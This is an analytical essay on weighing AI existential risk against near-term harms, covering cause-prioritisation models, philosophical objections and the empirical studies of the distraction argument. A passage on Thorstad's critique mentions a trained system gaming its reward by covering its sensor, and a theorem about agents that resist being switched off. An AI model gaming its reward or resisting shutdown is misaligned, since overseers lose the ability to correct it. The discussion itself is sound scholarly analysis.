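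The fund's recommendation at launch assumed a budget of $200 million. The model distributes the budget in steps of $2 million and lowers a fund's cost-effectiveness as that fund receives more. The researchers used 14 worldviews and nine aggregation methods. Five of the worldviews, with a combined credence of 30 per cent, give no weight to anything more than 100 years away. Readers who commented on the launch post put the share for animal welfare at 46 per cent. The rest of the money goes to global health and catastrophic risks. The commenters put the credence in consequentialist theories at 60 per cent. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that Rethink Priorities distributed more than $700,000 in the first round, according to the recommended split.

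Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* attributes the large share for animals to the number that suffer, the low cost of helping each one, and results that are easier to observe than those of catastrophic-risk work. Animals don't get everything, partly because some worldviews give them little weight and others value future people highly. The animal funds also can't use unlimited money well, so the best split depends on the size of the budget. A donor with $10,000 who followed the same method on her own might give it all to one fund.

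Changing an input sometimes affects the results less than one would expect. When a reader objected that AI might make today's animal charities irrelevant, Marcus Davis, one of the organisation's leaders, replied that the model already applied a 40 per cent AI-risk discount. Raising it to 90 per cent, he said, would move little more money to AI safety, and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks because the discount also applies to nuclear and biological work. Many worldviews direct money away from the AI fund because of their attitude to risk, and making the alternatives less effective doesn't change that attitude. Davis chose 40 per cent using his own judgement, after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes.

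Other inputs matter more, including the moral weight of invertebrates, where small changes can shift much of the animal budget because there are so many of them. Rethink Priorities acknowledges in its *Methodology* that the division of total extinction risk between AI, pandemics and nuclear war has a similar effect on the catastrophic-risk budget. The enormous scores for that budget also depend on the time-of-perils assumption, which Thorstad disputes. Duffy explained in the comments that the researchers adopted the assumption partly because it makes the calculation manageable and partly because it is common among people who work on these risks. She agreed that the model should also include futures in which the risk stays constant.

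Some of the estimates for near-term work are rough too. In comments on a forum copy of the distribution report, Duffy explained how she estimated that a dollar spares about 10 hens from cages, with a range of 3.6 to 29. She combined two estimates for one charity. The first was an evaluator's range of 2 to 44 hens. The second started from the charity's own figure of 2 hens, which she multiplied by 6 to 15 to allow for reforms happening sooner. She then cut the second estimate by 70 per cent, which she called a rough guess, because the next dollar probably achieves less than past dollars did. While answering a question from a reader, Vasco Grilo, she found that the published upper limit, 22, was a typing error. Grilo suggested that she also discount the evaluator's estimate, since it too describes past spending.

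Grilo's deeper objection was that the model leaves out soil animals. Cage-free campaigns change how much feed hens need, and so how much land farmers use, which could affect far more ants and termites than hens. Duffy replied that nobody knows enough about such effects to model them responsibly. Grilo answered that the model includes effects more than 500 years away, which are also very uncertain. Duffy responded that there are established ways to model extinction and researchers broadly agree that it would be bad, whereas nobody can say whether the effect on soil animals would be good or bad. Another commenter, Nick Laing, would have left out both the soil animals and the effects more than 500 years away.

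Laing argued that a project with so many subjective decisions needs a team with varied opinions, and that this one leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Davis disputed his description of the team and asked him to identify specific assumptions that were wrong. He also said he knew of no organisation in effective altruism (the movement most of these donors belong to), including his own, that was unbiased on the question. Publishing the inputs lets critics find individual mistakes, as Grilo did, but it is less useful against a bias spread across many small decisions that each look reasonable. Rethink Priorities has also received grants from organisations behind several of the funds it recommends. It discloses the grants and says these organisations had no part in its choices.

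The model now uses six aggregation methods, down from nine at launch. Each worldview now has separate settings for the chance that an effect fades over time and for the possibility that nobody can tell whether distant effects are good or bad. A multiplier for each fund and a separate calculation of extinction risk have replaced the single AI-risk discount. The multiplier can be above 1 if AI would make the fund's work more effective. The unit of value is now a year lived with disability.

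Rethink Priorities warns donors not to read the recommended split as accurate to the nearest percentage point, and says many nearby splits are probably just as defensible. It has promised a detailed sensitivity analysis but has not yet published it. Until it does, donors can test individual assumptions in the Donor Compass, but they can't easily see which combinations of reasonable assumptions would move most of the money from one cause to another.

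## Should existential risk and near-term harms be put on one scale at all?

Most of the calculations so far need a loss ratio, L, and L exists only if the planner can measure a catastrophe and an ordinary harm in the same unit. Some critics doubt that such a unit exists. Others think we know too little about the distant future to use it, or that adding up harms ignores the people who suffer them.

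### Values that compare only roughly

Two values are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures both, but they may still be comparable. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options *on a par*.

The usual way to test whether two options are equally good is to improve one of them slightly. Suppose the planner thinks that neither act N (the near-term programme) nor act X (prevention) is better. If they were equal, improving N so that it saved 10,001 people instead of 10,000 would make it better than X. Few people think that saving one more person would make N better, so the two acts can't have been equal.

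Some philosophers conclude that options like these can't be compared at all. Chang's reply, applied to this choice, is that preventing extinction is clearly better than curing one person's headache, and we can improve the near-term programme from there in tiny steps until it saves 10,000 lives. It would be odd if one of those steps suddenly made comparison impossible. This argument isn't decisive, because similar reasoning would suggest that adding grains of sand one at a time never makes a heap.

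A planner can represent parity roughly by using a range for L. Suppose every value from 500 to 5,000 is reasonable and there is no exact figure to discover. When p, the probability that X would prevent a catastrophe, is 0.001, X's advantage over N lies anywhere between −0.5 and 4 near-term gains. She therefore can't rank X and N, even if N is made 10 per cent better. She can still rank them at some other probabilities, because X is better for every L in the range if p is above 0.002, and N is better for every L in the range if p is below 0.0002.

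It also allows a foundation to end up with a worse option after two switches, neither of which looks like a loss. Suppose the foundation funds a version of N that saves 11,000 people. It sees no reason to prefer that version to X, so it switches to X. A few years later it switches to the ordinary version of N, which it also considers on a par with X. It now saves 1,000 fewer people than it did at the start. To avoid this, its staff have to remember what they gave up earlier.

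### What nobody knows about distant effects

*Cluelessness* means being unable to tell whether an act will do more good than harm in the long run. Greaves regards some cases as unproblematic. Helping someone across a road may change who is born centuries later, but we have no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones, so the possibilities cancel out. Other cases are harder because there are reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them against each other. Saving children from malaria might make a country richer and better able to fight pandemics, but it might also speed up the development of dangerous technology.

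Let δ be the amount by which N raises the chance of extinction, which is negative if N lowers it. X's advantage over N is then

(p + δ)L − 1.

Suppose the planner knows only that δ lies between −10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁸. If she counts only present people, L is 800,000 and δL is at most 0.008, so she can ignore it. If she gives future people enough weight that L is 10 billion, δL could be worth 100 near-term gains in either direction. X is then better for every possible δ only if p is above about 10⁻⁸, and for any smaller positive p the ranking depends on δ. Cluelessness is therefore a bigger problem for a planner who gives great weight to future people than for one who doesn't.

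Rethink Priorities contrasts such choices with deciding whether to study for an exam, where one can safely ignore how passing might affect the chance of global nuclear war. It also estimated how uncertainty grows as forecasts reach further ahead, and showed that someone who accounts for this may give distant estimates less weight. This reduces the influence of rough guesses about the far future, but it doesn't help a planner who can't tell whether an effect is good or bad.

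In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, argue that mathematical frameworks make guesses about existential risk seem more reliable than they are. They call this false precision. We can estimate the probability of heads by tossing a coin many times, but probabilities for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, come from asking experts for their opinions.

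The philosopher Huw Price thinks this difference is one of degree. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) recalls that no large trials had measured the risk of the space shuttle *Challenger* before it exploded in 1986. NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real rate at about 1 in 100. He argues that when doing nothing is also a choice, we have to work with rough estimates like these.

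This is a good reason to use rough probabilities but not to report them as single numbers. If p could be anywhere from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, the same factor of 1,000, a planner with an L of 800,000 should report that the evidence doesn't settle the choice.

Price's rule is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can ignore it. For AI, he suggests a crude upper limit of about one in 10 million, the accident rate of commercial flights. He answers the worry about tiny probabilities by pointing out that many experts' estimates of an AI disaster are far from tiny. But those estimates are of the total risk, not one programme's p, so the rule gives us a reason to take the danger seriously but no way to work out how much to spend on it.

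### Comparing people's claims one at a time

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. If we add up the viewers' disappointment, the total would outweigh his pain if enough people were watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his.

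*Contractualism* is the view that an act is right if we can justify it to each person it affects. Rethink Priorities applied this view to charity by comparing programmes on the number and strength of the moral claims they address per dollar, instead of on total welfare. It concluded that contractualism favours the most reliable global health programmes over existential-risk work, and probably over most work for animals, even when those have a higher expected value.

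Suppose N pays for operations for 10,000 patients who would otherwise die, and X lowers everyone's chance of being killed by 0.001. In a world of 8 billion people, X saves 8 million in expectation, 800 times as many as N. But a contractualist compares the claim of one patient, who will die without the operation, with the claim of one person who faces an extra 0.001 chance of death. The patient's claim is stronger, no matter how many people X protects.

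Bednets make the comparison closer because nobody knows in advance which children they will save. Suppose the 10,000 lives saved are spread across a larger group, and each person's claim is the reduction in her own risk:

| Who receives the near-term help | Each recipient's claim | Each person's claim to X | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 patients | 1 | 0.001 | N |
| 3 million children | 0.0033 | 0.001 | N |
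| 20 million children | 0.0005 | 0.001 | X |

L no longer affects the answer, which now depends on how concentrated the benefit is. Some contractualists would reject the last row. They think we must be able to justify our choice to the children who will actually die without nets, even though we can't name them. Each of those children loses a whole life, so their claim to N is stronger however many children receive nets. On both contractualist views, as on person-affecting views, people who would exist only because of X have no claim.

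The best reply is to ask what people would agree to before they knew who would fall ill. With 8 billion people and 10,000 patients, each person would have a 1-in-800,000 chance of needing the operation and a 1-in-1,000 chance of being saved by X, so everyone would prefer X. Contractualists can answer that real people already know something about their own risks. A mother in a malarial region knows that her child is in danger, and a donor in a rich country knows that his isn't.

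A planner who adds up harms can also give extra weight to near-term victims because they are poor or have suffered injustice. When L is 800,000 and p is 0.001, that weight would have to exceed 800 to change her choice. Few people would give one life 800 times the weight of another, so anyone who still prefers N probably rejects adding up harms or doubts that p is 0.001.

### The exchange rate in every budget

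Supporters of explicit comparison argue that every budget already trades one harm against another. Suppose a government funds N, which saves 10,000 people, and rejects a prevention programme that costs the same and has a p of one in 100,000. If its ministers maximise expected utility, they must think L is below 100,000, meaning that extinction is no worse than a billion deaths. There are 8 billion people alive, so the opposition could reasonably ask why. The ministers might reply that p is lower or that they don't believe in adding up deaths. Unless the trade-off is stated, critics can't examine it or the ministers' reasons for it.

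This defence is limited because the figure an observer calculates from a budget may not describe the ministers' reasons for it. Ministers who are contractualists never decided that extinction is no worse than a billion deaths, even though their budget implies it.

Müller and Spielkamp have a different worry, that using numbers draws attention to what is easy to quantify. A formal comparison tends to leave out dignity and justice because they are harder to put a figure on than trillions of future lives. They also object that cost-benefit analysis can't account for rights that no benefit may outweigh.

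A planner can partly answer this objection by first ruling out any act that violates rights, such as mass surveillance to catch people making biological weapons, and then comparing only the remaining acts. This works less well when she is dividing a budget, because some people's rights will go unprotected whichever programme she funds.

### Does talk of extinction distract from AI's present harms?

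The near-term harms in the AI debate include discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy. Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, but they think superintelligence receives too much attention and money. They cite the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has given to AI safety research. They argue that treating superintelligence as inevitable leaves citizens to discuss how to control it instead of whether anyone should build it. They also think the focus on superintelligence suits technology companies, which can fund safety research while avoiding responsibility for the harm they do now.

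In their view, the two sides can't have a real dialogue while longtermists use methods that always rank extinction above present harms. These methods do nearly always rank extinction higher for anyone who counts 10²⁴ future lives. But with an L of 800,000, the same methods favour near-term work whenever p is below 1.25 in a million.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out this "Distraction Argument" in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies focus discussion on the future, and leads politicians to focus legislation there too. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms.

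Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the first premise. They argue that ChatGPT is a better explanation for the rise in investment than talk of extinction, and that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite findings that public interest in AI ethics has grown or stayed level, but interest could have grown and still be lower than it would have been without the talk of extinction. They concede that there may be some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing about existential risk. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and published the 2023 pause letter.

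In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument in three experiments with 10,800 members of the public. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, and how much it would matter.

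| Effect of existential-risk headlines on | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Both figures in the first row and the February figure in the second row are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed significance after correction and didn't reappear in the larger June experiment. People in every June group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

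These experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. Participants didn't have to divide a budget and could become more worried about everything at once. In a University of Zurich news report, Hoes was careful to say only that discussing long-term risks doesn't *automatically* come at the expense of present ones.

Later studies have mostly tested which messages move people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. A LessWrong post, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reports similar results from a March 2026 trial by the Social Change Lab with 3,467 British adults, in which human extinction scored 14 out of 100 for willingness to act, the lowest of the harms tested. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*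 (2025) suggests that news coverage also focuses on tangible social harms.

None of this shows what happens inside governments and foundations, where a few people allocate most of the money. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts Hoes and Gilardi's evidence about individuals but considers the question still open for funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The $336 million doesn't settle the question either, because we don't know what the donors would otherwise have funded.

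### A disagreement about p more than L

The two sides may disagree less about values than their arguments suggest. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. When they paired optimists with pessimists, 82 per cent of the pairs reached incompatible conclusions. The disagreements came mainly from differing forecasts and beliefs about causes. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether we could recover from its failures.

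Such people disagree about p in the decision table. But podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and they were discussing whether a catastrophe will happen, not how to divide a budget. Speakers also left more than 40 per cent of their value judgements unstated, so the language models had to infer them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges one of the main arguments for a high p. That argument starts from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that different goals lead to the same means. Power helps achieve almost any goal, so advanced AI systems with very different goals might all seek it and permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument needs the much stronger claim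 that many kinds of AI system would pursue power far enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

One defence of that claim is that training often produces faulty goals. For example, a system rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but doubts they will become catastrophic in systems that understand human values. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, because it shows the model can recognise the right answer, not how an AI system would act if it had real goals and the means to pursue them.

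He also criticises a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Take an agent in a simple environment that values being switched off at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. If we shuffle these values among the states, the 3 usually lands on something other than being switched off. The theorem generalises this: under most such shuffles, keeping options open is at least as good as shutting down. Thorstad has three objections:

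- An agent that resists being switched off needn't want to disempower humanity.
- If we replaced the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, most shuffles would favour going there. Either the danger is easy to remove or counting states tells us little about behaviour.
- Shuffled values may not be ones the agent could easily have had. There are more ways to harm an old woman than to help her cross the road, but that doesn't make a well-brought-up person likely to harm her.

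Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments for this danger fall short, not that AI is safe. He infers that poverty, global health and climate change may deserve relatively more attention. How much more depends on how much of p remains without those arguments. Suppose L is 800,000 and a planner got 90 per cent of her p from the power-seeking argument, which she now rejects completely. If p was 0.001, it falls to 0.0001 and she still funds prevention. If it was five in a million, it falls to one in two million and she switches to N. His objections also don't address other dangers, such as people using AI to make biological weapons.

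### When one measure serves both aims

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied 3,555 papers on AI ethics, which mostly concerns present harms, and AI safety, which mostly concerns future ones. They classified 95.4 per cent as disengaged from the other field, and only 59 papers as serious attempts to connect the two. A paper counted as disengaged if it never mentioned the other field, so the figure doesn't prove hostility. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also found few links between the fields in a network of more than 6,000 papers. Yet Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields worry about opaque systems, results that others can't reproduce, and weak governance.

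Some policies address these shared problems. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's contracts stopped employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A law protecting employees who give such warnings would help whether they wanted to report a discriminatory product or one that could help terrorists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that researchers from both fields work together to design evaluations and test systems for faults.

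Suppose a policy, Y, costs the same as N, brings the whole near-term gain, and also prevents the catastrophe in a fraction b of the cases in which X would. Y is at least as good as N in every state, so a supporter of near-term work can choose it without accepting any value of L. But Y is better than X in expected utility only if

(1 − b)pL < 1.

When p is 0.001 and L is 2,000, b must be above one half, meaning that Y must prevent more than half of the catastrophes that X would. If L is instead 800,000, Y must prevent at least 99.875 per cent of them. Supporters of existential-risk work may therefore welcome Y in addition to X but refuse to replace X with it.

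Müller and Spielkamp suggest that ordinary work on accountability may be a policy like Y. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, and weak democracies might fail to cooperate against an existential threat. They acknowledge that this needs more research. If they are right, N is more valuable, but that wouldn't by itself show that N is better than X.

A broad policy can also burden companies more than a narrow one. Newsom objected that the bill he vetoed focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as disruptive, but he also worried about the burden on AI companies. Covering the smaller models too might have answered his first objection but increased that burden.

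### What a comparison should disclose

Anyone who publishes a comparison should give enough detail for readers to redo it with their own assumptions. For the running example, the disclosure could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | N saves 10,000 people. The catastrophe kills 8 billion. Future people don't count. |
| Baseline | Neither programme receives money. |
| States | Catastrophe unless X (0.001), no threat (0.989), catastrophe regardless (0.01). X never backfires. |
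| Loss ratio, L | 800,000, from counting every life equally |
| Pivotal probability, p | 0.001, an illustrative figure with no data behind it |
| Decision rule | Expected utility |
| Break-even values | p = 1.25 in a million if L is 800,000; L = 1,000 if p is 0.001 |

The description of outcomes should also identify who bears each harm and list any unquantified harms, such as loss of dignity. Experts' priorities can vary with the question, so the publisher should include the exact wording of any survey questions used to estimate L or p. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 risks when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns for the next five years, but twentieth when specialists rated severity. For an AI programme, the publisher should also break p down by the argument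 that supports each part, so that a reader who agrees with Thorstad can remove the share that depends on power-seeking and see whether the recommendation changes.
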